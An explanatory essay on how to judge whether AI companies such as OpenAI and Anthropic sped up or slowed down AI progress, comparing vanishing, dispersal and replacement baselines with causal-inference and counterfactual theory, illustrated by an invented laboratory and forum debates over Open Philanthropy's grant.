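# Did an AI organisation speed up or slow down AI? Choosing the world to compare it with

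## What it means to say an organisation sped up AI

An organisation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Arguments about impact in AI mostly concern a few companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Critics say such a company made powerful AI arrive sooner. Defenders tend to reply that somebody else would have built the same thing, or that the company made AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

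OpenAI may well have sped up AI compared with a world that never had OpenAI, even though others would have built the same thing if it had disappeared in the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes close to the critics' claim in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). He writes that the world took notice when the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that after GPT-4 artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) no longer seemed a crazy thing to consider. Defenders can point to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview on stage in which Anthropic's chief executive said that his company had a first version of Claude just before ChatGPT came out and held it back for roughly six months. If OpenAI had disappeared that autumn, Claude would have been there to take ChatGPT's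 place. But Amodei and his co-founders had come from OpenAI, so if nobody had ever started OpenAI, it is far from clear that Anthropic would have existed to build Claude.

An invented laboratory, Lab L, opens in January 2018 and in January 2024 becomes the first to reach a certain milestone, the level of AI capability whose arrival date people want to compare. How much Lab L sped up AI depends on the baseline, the alternative world with which the actual one is compared. A critic uses the vanishing baseline, in which Lab L, its people and its money are all gone and the first rival reaches the milestone in January 2026. The critic concludes that Lab L sped AI up by 24 months. A defender uses the replacement baseline, in which another organisation takes Lab L's place and reaches the milestone in March 2024, and concludes that Lab L made a difference of two months, which is next to nothing. Neither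 has made a mistake, and they contradict each other only if they mean the same baseline. People who argue about real companies seldom say which baseline they are using.

### The founders and their worry about AI

The argument is sharper than in most industries because worry about AI had a part in the founding of the companies themselves. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had long thought that such a machine could endanger humanity. Altman and his co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 and, according to OpenAI's anniversary essay, started work in January 2016 with about fifteen people. Altman and another founder, Elon Musk, had already warned in public about advanced AI, but the essay doesn't give that fear as a reason for founding OpenAI. It describes the company as a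 long shot that a few optimists thought worth taking. Amodei, who became OpenAI's vice president of research, told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI began with claims about building the technology in the right way. He and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him left at the end of 2020. They had measured how models improved with more computation and data, and they expected the improvement to continue. OpenAI's leaders broadly shared that expectation, but Amodei's group judged that they were not taking safety seriously. Concern about risk is therefore the stated reason Anthropic exists as a separate company, whereas it was one motive among others at DeepMind and OpenAI. This account of Anthropic's founding comes from Amodei, its chief executive, who has an obvious interest in it.

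### One world observed, the other missing

Statisticians have a standard way to write such comparisons, which *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces with two heart transplant patients. Zeus receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. Without the transplant, he would have been alive that day, so the transplant caused his death. Hera also receives a new heart and survives, but she would have survived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her survival.

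Let A stand for the treatment, with A = 1 if the organisation exists and A = 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome with the organisation and Y(0) the outcome without it. These are the two potential outcomes, and the effect is the difference between them:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

If the outcome is the milestone's arrival date, Lab L's figures on the vanishing baseline are Y(1) = January 2024 and Y(0) = January 2026. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is −24 months because the date moved earlier. The speed effect is the reverse, Y(0) − Y(1) = +24 months, so that it is positive when the organisation brought the milestone forward and negative when it caused a delay.

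Lab L exists, so we can observe Y(1), but we can only guess at Y(0) because the world without the lab never happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: no one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so no one can observe the effect. He described two ways around it, and neither works well here. The statistical one is to give the treatment to some members of a population, withhold it from others and compare the averages. This requires many units, and the history of AI is only one.

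Holland's other way is to assume that a unit stays the same over time, so that an earlier measurement can stand in for the missing outcome. His example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on feels sure that the lamp would otherwise have stayed off, but they would be less sure if it had just been flickering on and off by itself. AI progress also varies a great deal on its own. Anyone who compares the pace of the field before and after Lab L opened has to assume that chips, budgets and ideas would have stood still without the lab, when in fact they would have kept changing.

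Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the four years after the split from OpenAI had been almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of doing things. This is a reasonable way to compare how the two companies behave, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of them, because they existed in the same world and reacted to each other. Hernán and Robins call this complication interference. In their example, if Hera's heart transplant upsets Zeus so much that he doesn't survive his own, then "the effect of the transplant on Zeus" has no single value unless we specify whether Hera had one too. Likewise, Anthropic's effect depends on whether OpenAI exists, and vice versa.

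### The closest world without the organisation

Y(0) lies in a world nobody can visit, so we need an account of what makes a statement about it true. *Causation* (1973), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives the account from which much of the later discussion starts. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and some possible worlds are closer to ours than others, meaning that they resemble it more. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. (The statement is also trivially true if no world with A is possible.) Where there is a set of closest worlds with A, the statement is true when C holds in all of them. So "without Lab L, the milestone would have come later" is true if the milestone comes later in all the closest worlds that lack Lab L.

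The answer depends on which world counts as "closest". Lewis deliberately left open how to weigh similarities between worlds. He thought that the vagueness of similarity makes causation itself vague, and that a correct analysis should not hide this. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) recalls a well-known pair of sentences about Julius Caesar in command in the Korean War, one saying that he would have used the atom bomb and the other that he would have used catapults. A speaker can properly assert either one in a suitable context, but not both together. The first keeps Caesar's temperament but gives him modern weapons, while the second keeps the weapons of his own time. Much of the disagreement over AI companies is likewise about which facts to hold fixed in the comparison.

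Still, the 1979 paper narrows the choice. Lewis argued that in ordinary contexts people keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed change, make the smallest change needed, and let events follow the usual laws from there. The point where the two histories part is the divergence point. One objection to this procedure starts from the fact that most people accept there would have been a nuclear war if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. A world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory seems to pick the wrong one. Lewis answered that approximate resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing, while exact match before the change and the absence of large, scattered violations of natural law ("miracles", in his usage) count for a lot.

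Three consequences follow for Lab L. A defender cannot argue that the closest world without it must contain a similar laboratory because history would then look most like ours. That is the mistake about Nixon's button over again. Whether a substitute appears depends on how events run after the divergence point, and that takes evidence about rivals and investors. The vanishing baseline also does badly on this ranking. To make dozens of people and all their money disappear takes a great many miracles, while one investor's refusal may be enough to keep Lab L from opening. (Someone may still choose the vanishing baseline for a reason, for instance to measure everything that those people and that money contributed. It just isn't the closest world.)

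The remaining consequence is that the founders' motives stay the same. On the ordinary reading of "if there had been no Anthropic", the dispute at OpenAI still happens, but somehow no company comes of it. The other reading is that there would have to have been no dispute, which leaves a harmonious OpenAI with its safety researchers still in place. Lewis called this back-tracking, because it changes the past to explain the change in the present. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and the question is whether Jack would help if Jim asked him today. Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so someone who back-tracks could conclude that there would have been no quarrel and Jack would have helped. On the ordinary reading, they still quarrelled, Jim somehow overcomes his pride, and Jack refuses.

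"Caused" can also mean something weaker. In the 1973 paper, Lewis allowed that one event can cause another through a chain of steps even if the later event would have happened anyway from some other cause. In this sense, OpenAI can be a cause of the boom that followed ChatGPT even if the boom would have come anyway. The speed effect instead measures how much the date depended on the organisation.

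### "Without them" names many interventions

Even with the past held fixed, several small changes could have kept Lab L from opening. If its main investor says no and backs another team, which takes Lab L's place, the milestone arrives in March 2024, two months late. If the founders fall out in the last week, and they and their funders go off to work elsewhere (the dispersal baseline), it arrives in October 2024, nine months late. If both worlds are equally close, Lewis's rule settles whether the milestone would have come later, but not whether the delay would have exceeded six months. "It would have come later" is true, because it holds in both worlds. "It would have come more than six months later" and "it would have come within six months" are both false, because each holds in only one.

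Researchers in causal inference call this difficulty "multiple versions of treatment". In Hernán and Robins's example, Zeus might live if Asclepios performs his heart transplant and die if Hygieia does, so "the effect of a heart transplant on Zeus" is undefined until someone names the surgeon. In a harder case, Zeus gains 20 kilograms in his late thirties because he gives up exercise, and has a fatal heart attack at 49. If he had gained the same weight by eating more, he would not have had a fatal heart attack by 50, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value. For a study of exercise, Hernán and Robins want the researcher to state even how people would otherwise spend the time, such as rehearsing with a band or watching television. For a laboratory, the matching question is what its founders, staff and funders would do without it.

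VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, put this into the notation. They write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k the version of it. In their surgery example the versions belong to the treated side, since three surgeons can operate while "no surgery" comes in one form. An organisation's case is the reverse. Lab L existed in exactly one way, which is on record, and could have been absent in many:

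- Y(1) = January 2024, the actual date
- Y(0, vanishing) = January 2026, a speed effect of +24 months
- Y(0, dispersal) = October 2024, a speed effect of +9 months
- Y(0, replacement) = March 2024, a speed effect of +2 months

Averaging is sometimes legitimate. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon may care most about the average result over all the surgeons who might operate. Somebody who advised Lab L's founders in 2018, and had no control over what would happen without the lab, was in a similar position. With even odds on dispersal and replacement, the expected speed effect was (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5 months. That figure might be the right one for judging the founders' decision, but it is not the effect relative to either world, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the odds.

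Hernán and Robins concede that a completely precise description of the intervention is impossible, and also unnecessary. No one needs to specify whether joggers go round the park clockwise, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. The description is exact enough when "no meaningful vagueness remains", which experts have to judge. The intervention can also be one that nobody could carry out, such as going back and cancelling OpenAI. But specifying it exactly narrows the claim. Hernán and Robins observe that once a researcher has specified exactly how people become obese, the study is about that procedure and no longer about obesity. In the same way, a fully specified claim about Lab L is a claim about an investor's refusal in 2018, and "the effect of Lab L" is shorthand for that claim.

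Some epidemiologists think that the approach moves the problem without solving it. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to* VanderWeele and other correspondents, complained that "intervention" is unclear too, and asked what makes one well defined. They have a point, since agreement among experts is a weak criterion, especially in a field where the experts work for the companies under discussion. For dates, though, we can roughly check whether the vagueness matters. It does if two readers can interpret "without Lab L" differently and arrive at dates 22 months apart, as the critic and the defender did.

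### Speed and conduct

An organisation's conduct effect is the difference it makes to how people build, release and regulate AI, apart from its effect on when the milestone arrives. One effect can be harmful while the other is beneficial. For example, a company could bring dangerous systems forward by a year and also leave every rival with better safety tests.

Both chief executives claim that their companies changed the conduct of others. OpenAI's essay credits the company with iterative deployment, the practice of releasing early versions so that society and the technology can adjust to each other. Altman says it was controversial at the time and is now the industry standard. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter security and release rules to measured levels of risk, and that the other companies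 followed within months. In both cases, the evidence shows only that others did the same later, not what they would have done otherwise. Rivals with safety staff and nervous regulators might have arrived at similar policies by themselves.

An organisation's conduct is easily confused with its effect on the speed of AI. Anthropic held back Claude for six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and, Amodei said, unsure that it wanted to be the one to start a race. That decision about conduct delayed one product, but a milestone is reached when any organisation reaches it, and ChatGPT came out anyway, so the delay may not have affected the speed of AI at all.

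The speed effect and the conduct effect can also require different amounts of detail in the baseline. VanderWeele and Hernan note that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not for another. Suppose that Lab L publishes its safety tests before each release and that its rivals now do the same because of it. Either of two organisations could have replaced Lab L. Both would have reached the milestone in March 2024, but only one would have published its tests. The speed effect is two months whichever one replaces Lab L. If the replacement is the one that publishes, Lab L's conduct effect on testing may be close to zero. If it is the other, Lab L may be the reason that anybody outside the laboratories sees the results.

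## Stating the question: whose choice, from what date, measured how

Anyone choosing a baseline must first settle what the answer is for, whose effect they want to know, when the two histories diverge, and what to measure. It is easy to mix two baselines in one sentence. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, a LessWrong post, Andrew Critch (2023) praised OpenAI's testimony to Congress for helping humanity come to grips with the risk from AI. In a single parenthesis, the post compares this with a world where OpenAI made its testimony or products less accessible, and also with a world without OpenAI. The first world differs from ours by a few decisions about publicity, while the second requires undoing everything the company did from 2015 on.

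### What the answer is for

A historian appraising OpenAI can use everything that has happened since its founding, but a founder, funder, employee or regulator who wants advice can use only what they know when they decide. The alternatives they compare should differ only in what they control.

The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The foundation, which worked on risks from advanced AI among other causes, announced in March 2017 that it would give $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the foundation thought the money was probably useful in itself, but based its case for the grant on the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also says OpenAI had significant other sources of money.

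Six years later, people were still arguing about whether the grant had done harm. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it quite likely the foundation's best grant for counterfactual positive impact, because the board seat made OpenAI easier to influence. Nick Laing objected that Greenblatt had left out acceleration. He argued that if the grant contributed even 0.001 per cent to speeding up the race, it could still be strongly net negative. Someone replied that 0.001 per cent more speed would be an amazingly good deal in return for an OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). If the milestone were ten years away, 0.001 per cent would be about 53 minutes, so the reply is persuasive on those numbers. But the numbers were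 made up for the argument, and one participant thought the true speed-up was far larger.

The relevant comparison is a world in which OpenAI exists but doesn't receive the grant, since the company had been at work for over a year when the grant arrived and a refusal wouldn't have closed it. Defenders of the grant have argued on the same forum that OpenAI would have raised its next money sooner, or that its other backers would have given more. A critic there replied with the example of an urn, in which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a very impressive model. The grant would pay for 30 draws, which have a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of succeeding at least once. For a laboratory with no other money, the grant therefore raises the chance of success from zero to 26 per cent. For a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws, it raises the chance from 95.1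 to 96.4 per cent. The critic accepted that the grant would matter less to a laboratory with more money, so the disagreement was about how much other money OpenAI could have found before it had anything impressive to show.

The founders' decision in 2015 needs a different comparison, because they were choosing whether to create OpenAI. Karnofsky distinguished the founding from the grant in an interview quoted in the 2023 thread. He guessed that OpenAI was more interested in the risks than the company in its place would have been. He called the grant "a completely different thing", because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. So one can consistently think that OpenAI did harm and the grant did good, or the reverse.

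The foundation's own plan for judging the grant blurred this. It would consider renewal by asking whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. An excellent OpenAI would have passed on the first count even if the grant had changed nothing. (The announcement is also better evidence of the foundation's purpose than of OpenAI's merits. OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication, and it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to his sister.)

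An employee deciding whether to join a laboratory should compare themselves with whoever would get the job instead. A regulator needs a different comparison, because its rules can also bind the replacements. "Somebody else would have built it" is a serious reply to a founder who is thinking of staying out, but a much weaker one to a government that can tell everybody in its territory to wait.

### Whose effect

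Greenblatt thought the $30 million grant had a tiny effect on the speed of AI, much smaller than the effect of people's work. He guessed that people at OpenAI motivated by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had sped AI up by somewhere between six months and three years. He added that his guess was higher than most people's, and that most of them were not there because of the grant. Both judgements come from one participant in one thread, and neither is an estimate of OpenAI's own effect.

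The unit can be larger still, such as a whole movement. The thread's opening question listed support for three companies from people worried about AI: early investments in DeepMind, the grant to OpenAI, and investments in Anthropic. It also listed less direct help, such as job recommendations and a 2015 conference that Elon Musk attended before he co-founded OpenAI. It asked participants to start with grants that anyone could verify, because talk about indirect support easily gets vague. That was sensible, since a grant has a date and an amount. Anyone who removes a whole movement from the comparison world has to decide who belonged to it, and must also remove its safety research and warnings.

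A commenter under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* took the movement as the unit anyway: "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." Without the counterfactual, this is only a claim of causation in Lewis's weaker sense, and the race might have started just as early without the movement.

A team can also be an awkward unit to study. Anthropic's founders influenced AI through both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither company's effect includes all of theirs.

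The effects of the parts also don't have to add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose that Lab L, the invented laboratory, had two founders and would not have opened without both. If it had not opened, everyone would have dispersed and the milestone would have come nine months later. Each founder can correctly say "I brought it forward by nine months", but together they also brought it forward by nine months, not eighteen. Adding up personal effects to get a company's effect, or companies' effects to get a movement's, can easily count the same months twice.

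### When the histories part

Suppose that OpenAI never starts in 2015. DeepMind is still at work inside Google, and OpenAI's would-be founders, staff and backers are free to do something else. None of OpenAI's models exist, and the dispute that led to Anthropic never happens. As late as 2017, Open Philanthropy could name only OpenAI and DeepMind as companies that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and explicitly aimed at transformative AI, with Vicarious as a possible third. This comparison means estimating more than a decade of AI development without OpenAI, and the evidence about how it would have gone gets weaker with each year after 2015.

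If the divergence point moves to early 2020, just before OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor GPT-2, the comparison world still has GPT-2 and Google's researchers and chips. It lacks the demonstration that a much larger model would be much more capable. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, that insight seems to have been what DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories lacked.

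In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 per cent interval from 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three rough estimates (25, 2 and 12 months), so it is less precise than it looks. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had already begun to scale up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Irving's account fits an effect of months better than one of many years.

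A commenter under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* came to a far larger figure from almost the same starting point. The commenter thought that without OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), something like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later. They described the number as eyeballing and asked for better ones. It doesn't flatly contradict Cottier's six months, which measures only the effect of news about one model on two rivals, whereas the commenter removed two bets and estimated the delay until somebody built a usable chatbot. However, Cottier drew on compute trends and interviews, while the commenter relied on an impression of how few organisations would have tried.

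The last divergence point is the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT. By then Cottier could list nine models comparable to GPT-3 from other developers, including DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. Google also had its own chatbot, well known because one of its engineers believed it was sentient. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying in October 2025 that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Another commenter in the 2023 exchange had guessed about six months for Google and others. Pichai has an interest in showing that Google was close, and he admitted that the chatbot still had a lot of issues, but Amodei's story of the Claude that Anthropic held back also suggests that another company's chatbot was close to launch.

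Google's speed after ChatGPT's release is poor evidence of how fast it would have moved otherwise, because it was responding to an emergency. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" at Google, which then accelerated its work and launched the chatbot Bard.

The guesses shrink from years to months as the divergence point moves from 2020 to 2022, partly because a comparison that starts in 2022 treats GPT-3's influence as part of the background. Google and DeepMind were close behind in 2022 partly because GPT-3 had shown them what to build. Google's chatbot is therefore good evidence against the claim that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI by years, but not against the same claim about OpenAI as a whole.

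### What to measure

Someone who fears the milestone itself would naturally measure by its arrival date, while someone drafting a law that takes effect in 2027 may care more about how capable AI will be that year. The two measures can give different results. If the price of chips alone determined when the milestone arrived, an organisation could make the systems of 2023 much more capable without changing that date.

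A third measure is preparation time, the years between the first public warning and the milestone. In the invented example of Lab L, the warning is language models that anyone can use, and the milestone is now a later one than the lab reached in 2024.

| | With Lab L | Without Lab L |
|---|---|---|
| Language models arrive | 2022 | 2025 |
| Milestone arrives | 2032 | 2033 |
| Preparation time | 10 years | 8 years |

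Lab L has a speed effect of +12 months, which is bad news for anyone who wants the milestone to come late. Yet people have ten years to prepare in place of eight. If W is the date of the warning and M the date of the milestone, with 1 and 0 again standing for the worlds with and without the laboratory, then:

change in preparation time = (W₀ − W₁) − (M₀ − M₁) = 3 − 1 = +2 years

An organisation adds preparation time if it brings the warning forward by more than it does the milestone. Which column is better depends on how people would use the years. If they can do useful work only after seeing a language model, the column with Lab L is better. If theoretical work done before 2022 is just as useful, the extra year before the milestone matters more than the table shows.

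Commenters under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* argued about how OpenAI had affected the time available for useful alignment research. One thought that most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end, because it pictured an advanced AI as more like a computer program than a human mind. On this view, researchers would have had more years without OpenAI but little use for them. A reply made the same point more generally, saying that the time that counts begins when researchers "can make real technical headway", and that OpenAI had brought that beginning forward by much more than it had brought forward the arrival of AGI.

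A further comment pointed out that this depends on whether the gap between language models and AGI can change. Its author guessed that the gap is mostly fixed, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive the development of AGI themselves. In the invented example, if the gap is fixed at eight years, language models in 2022 mean a milestone in 2030, so Lab L has brought the milestone forward by three years without adding any time to prepare.

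Investment makes the gap harder to maintain. Another commenter objected that public models attract hype and investment as well as awareness, and that most of the investment goes into making AI more capable. If investors excited by Lab L's models bring the milestone forward from 2032 to 2030, the two extra years of preparation are lost. If they bring it forward to 2029, people have seven years to prepare, one fewer than if Lab L had never existed.

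The usual answer is that the money was coming anyway. One participant said that hype and funding were inevitable once research reached a certain point, and that it was better to have them early, while there was still time to rein AI in. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* responds similarly to the complaint that OpenAI had spurred its rivals, arguing that this would have happened whenever anyone released an equivalent AI. But if a boom follows the first good chatbot whenever it appears, and the milestone follows the boom after a set number of years, then the time between boom and milestone is again fixed, and starting early adds none.

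The argument for an early start therefore needs a reason why a later boom would run faster, and falling chip prices provide one. Developers of a chatbot that first appeared in 2025 could afford more computing power and scale it up more quickly. OpenAI has used this argument about AGI itself. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because less unused computing power would be available. This is a coherent reason to expect ten years instead of eight. Whether it outweighs the investment that ChatGPT attracted is an empirical question, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

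Preparation also started at different times for different people. As one commenter pointed out, safety researchers were already doing good work on OpenAI's earlier models before ChatGPT, which didn't change their work very much. Their preparation had started by 2022 at the latest, so ChatGPT could change only when it ended. For the public, preparation started with ChatGPT, unless another release would have alarmed people at an equally early stage of the technology. The commenter who gave Google six months doubted that another release would have done so. Without the rapid succession of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4, people might have got used to AI gradually and never become alarmed. In that case, the world without OpenAI reaches the milestone with no public warning, so there is no date from which to count the public's preparation time.

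## The possible worlds without the organisation

In August 2020, a user of the online forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI was increasing the existential risks related to AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future. A commenter called Vaniver replied that "increasing" needs a baseline, and that it wasn't obvious which one to pick. Vaniver's example was a former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Someone who asks whether MIRI reduces those risks could be comparing our world with one where its whole staff vanishes, one where MIRI collapses and the staff find other jobs, one where another body absorbs it, or one where the same people stay on without a meaningful mission. Or they might only want to know what would happen if MIRI had slightly more or less money.

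The asker then added a baseline in which OpenAI doesn't exist but its researchers still do. One participant thought that OpenAI gave its safety researchers more support, and more engineers, than they would probably have had otherwise. This argument fits the baseline, which keeps the researchers and removes their employer. Another participant argued that OpenAI, which had capped its investors' profits, made it less likely that a purely for-profit company would be first to build transformative AI. This argument fits less well because it depends on where the researchers would go without OpenAI, which the asker didn't specify. It looks strong if they all join Google but weak if they start another non-profit.

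### What each baseline removes

In the invented example of Lab L, a milestone later than the January 2024 one arrives in month 120 in the actual world, counting from the lab's opening.

| Baseline | What is different | Milestone arrives | Speed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The lab, its people and its money are all gone | Month 132 | +12 months |
| Dispersal | The lab is gone, but its people and funders act elsewhere | Month 123 | +3 months |
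| Replacement | Another organisation takes the lab's place | Month 121 | +1 month |
| Different views | The same people build the lab without their beliefs about risk | Month 117 | −3 months |

The positive effects are smaller than the 24, nine and two months by which Lab L brought forward the earlier milestone, because its rivals have had longer to catch up.

The vanishing baseline includes only the rest of the field, without Lab L's people or money. It is misleading for judging the decision to open Lab L, because it credits the lab with talent that its staff would have used anywhere. The dispersal figure separates the people's contribution from the lab's. Without Lab L, the same people and money would still have brought the milestone forward from month 132 to month 123. Bringing them together in one laboratory accounts for only the remaining three months.

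Dispersal therefore measures what an organisation adds to its own members. They might not do the same work elsewhere, and assuming that they would is the usual mistake. Vaniver pointed out that a researcher whom OpenAI refused computing power might get as much from another employer, or more. But someone with a good idea for improving machine learning may not care much what it is used for, and an employer can move them from missile guidance to cancer detection. So anyone using a dispersal baseline has to specify who would hire whom. If Lab L's best engineers would have joined a faster rival, dispersal could even bring the milestone forward, and Lab L would then have slowed AI down by keeping them from that rival.

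In the absorption world, the team stays together under a new owner. This comparison is useful for asking whether the organisation's independence mattered. (Google did buy DeepMind, so in that case the comparison is with a world where DeepMind stayed independent.) An absorbed team may reach the milestone in the same month as the independent one, but the conduct effect could still be large because the new owner decides what to release and how much to test it.

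The replacement baseline isolates what this organisation did that the next in line would not have done, but people often misuse it by not naming the next in line. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, considers how to judge Mikhail Gorbachev's part in ending the Cold War. He would study the other men who could have led the Soviet Union in 1985, among them Grishin, Romanov and Ligachev, and infer their policies from their records and the conditions they would have faced. A claim that "someone else would have built it" should likewise name the laboratories that could have had the money and the staff. It should also say where the missing organisation's own people go, because a replacement that hires them differs from one that has to compete with them.

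The different-views baseline keeps the people, the money and the laboratory, and removes only the founders' worry about AI. Lab L's −3 means that the same laboratory without that worry would have arrived three months sooner. This baseline shows whether the worry made a difference, but it assumes that people who never worried about AI would still have opened an AI laboratory. Vaniver's version of MIRI with an empty mission also keeps the staff in their jobs, but for the speed of AI it is much closer to the vanishing baseline, because the staff do nothing useful at MIRI and aren't free to do anything useful elsewhere.

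A marginal change affects only part of the budget, as in the argument over Open Philanthropy's grant. Estimates go wrong when people scale the effect of such a change up or down. Vaniver suggested that firing any one of MIRI's employees might make things worse, even though none of the people it could still hire would make things better. A small cut and a small increase can have effects of different sizes. Suppose that Lab L spent $300 million to gain its three months relative to dispersal. The average is a month for each $100 million, but another $100 million might have gained a week, or nothing.

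### The smallest change that will do

With this many baselines to choose from, people can pick the one that suits them. Lebow notes that the choice of counterfactual can determine an assessment by itself. He argues that the Allied victory in the First World War, conventionally seen as good because it kept an expansionist power from dominating Europe, was a disaster for Polish Jews, because if Germany had won there would almost certainly have been no Hitler and no Holocaust. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which scholars construct to support an interpretation or policy they already prefer.

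The best-known rules against this come from political science. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria:

1. State clearly what is supposed to change and what is supposed to follow.
2. Spell out the principles that connect the change with the result, and check that they are compatible with each other and with the change.
3. Alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
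4. Keep the connecting principles consistent with well-established theory.
5. Keep them consistent with well-established statistics.
6. Draw testable implications from them, and see whether these hold in other cases.

The rule about altering few facts, which resembles Lewis's smallest change, goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Lebow illustrates it by asking how the Cold War would have gone without President Reagan. Moving John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres in 1981 is more plausible than inventing a complicated story in which Reagan loses the 1980 election. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, the philosopher of history Virmajoki (2020) gives a practical reason for the rule, which is that we may have no real cases to compare with a far-fetched world. Many investors have refused to back a laboratory, so we can learn from those cases what might happen if one refused Lab L, but we have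 no record of anything like a world in which nobody in 2018 took any interest in AI.

Lebow thinks several small, realistic changes can make a better comparison than one big, unrealistic one. He also objects to changes that have no cause. Pascal remarked that an ugly nose on Cleopatra would have altered Roman history, and Lebow rejects this example because nothing in the situation gave her a different nose. He doesn't object to small causes having big effects. So the best way to remove Lab L is to suppose something that nearly happened, such as a refusal by an investor who had hesitated.

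An imagined history can start with a small change and still be unlikely, because it may need many later steps to go a certain way. Lebow imagines a world in which Mozart lives to 65 and invents a new style that restrains Romanticism, which spares Europe two world wars. Claims about AI companies can depend on just as many steps. One might claim that without OpenAI, nobody else would soon have published a model like GPT-3, so Google and DeepMind would have kept theirs small, no chatbot would have excited the public, investors would have stayed away, and the chip factories would never have been built. Each of these five steps is believable, but if each has an even chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, about 3 per cent.

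This does not prove that AI would have come just as soon. The history in which another company steps in is also one particular story with several steps. Lebow advises stating whether the claim concerns one specific world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world other than ours. "Without Lab L the milestone would have come later" covers a large set of worlds, so it can be very probable even though every detailed account of how it came later is improbable.

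Describing a possible world in detail makes it seem more likely. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues that Lebow reports, people who read scenarios about how patients' lives might go after therapy rated those outcomes as likelier than people who hadn't read them did, even when everyone knew the scenarios were hypothetical. Lebow and Tetlock used the same tendency to make a past event seem less inevitable. They asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis had been. Experts who first saw three points at which it might have gone differently found it less inevitable, and those who also saw arguments for each point found it less inevitable still. The same exercise could help someone who thinks that ChatGPT was bound to happen in 2022. But it pushes people towards whichever story they have just heard, so anyone who tries it should describe the world where another organisation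 fills the gap in as much detail as the world where none does.

### Keeping the other facts compatible

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called the compatibility in the second criterion cotenability. A fact is cotenable with a supposition unless the fact would have been false had the supposition been true. Take the claim that a certain match would have lit if someone had struck it, which relies on other facts, such as that the match was dry and that there was oxygen. It is also a fact that the match never lit. Someone who holds that fact fixed along with the oxygen can reason that the match would have stayed unlit when struck, and so must have been wet. Goodman's remedy was to hold fixed only cotenable facts, which include the match's dryness but not its failure to light.

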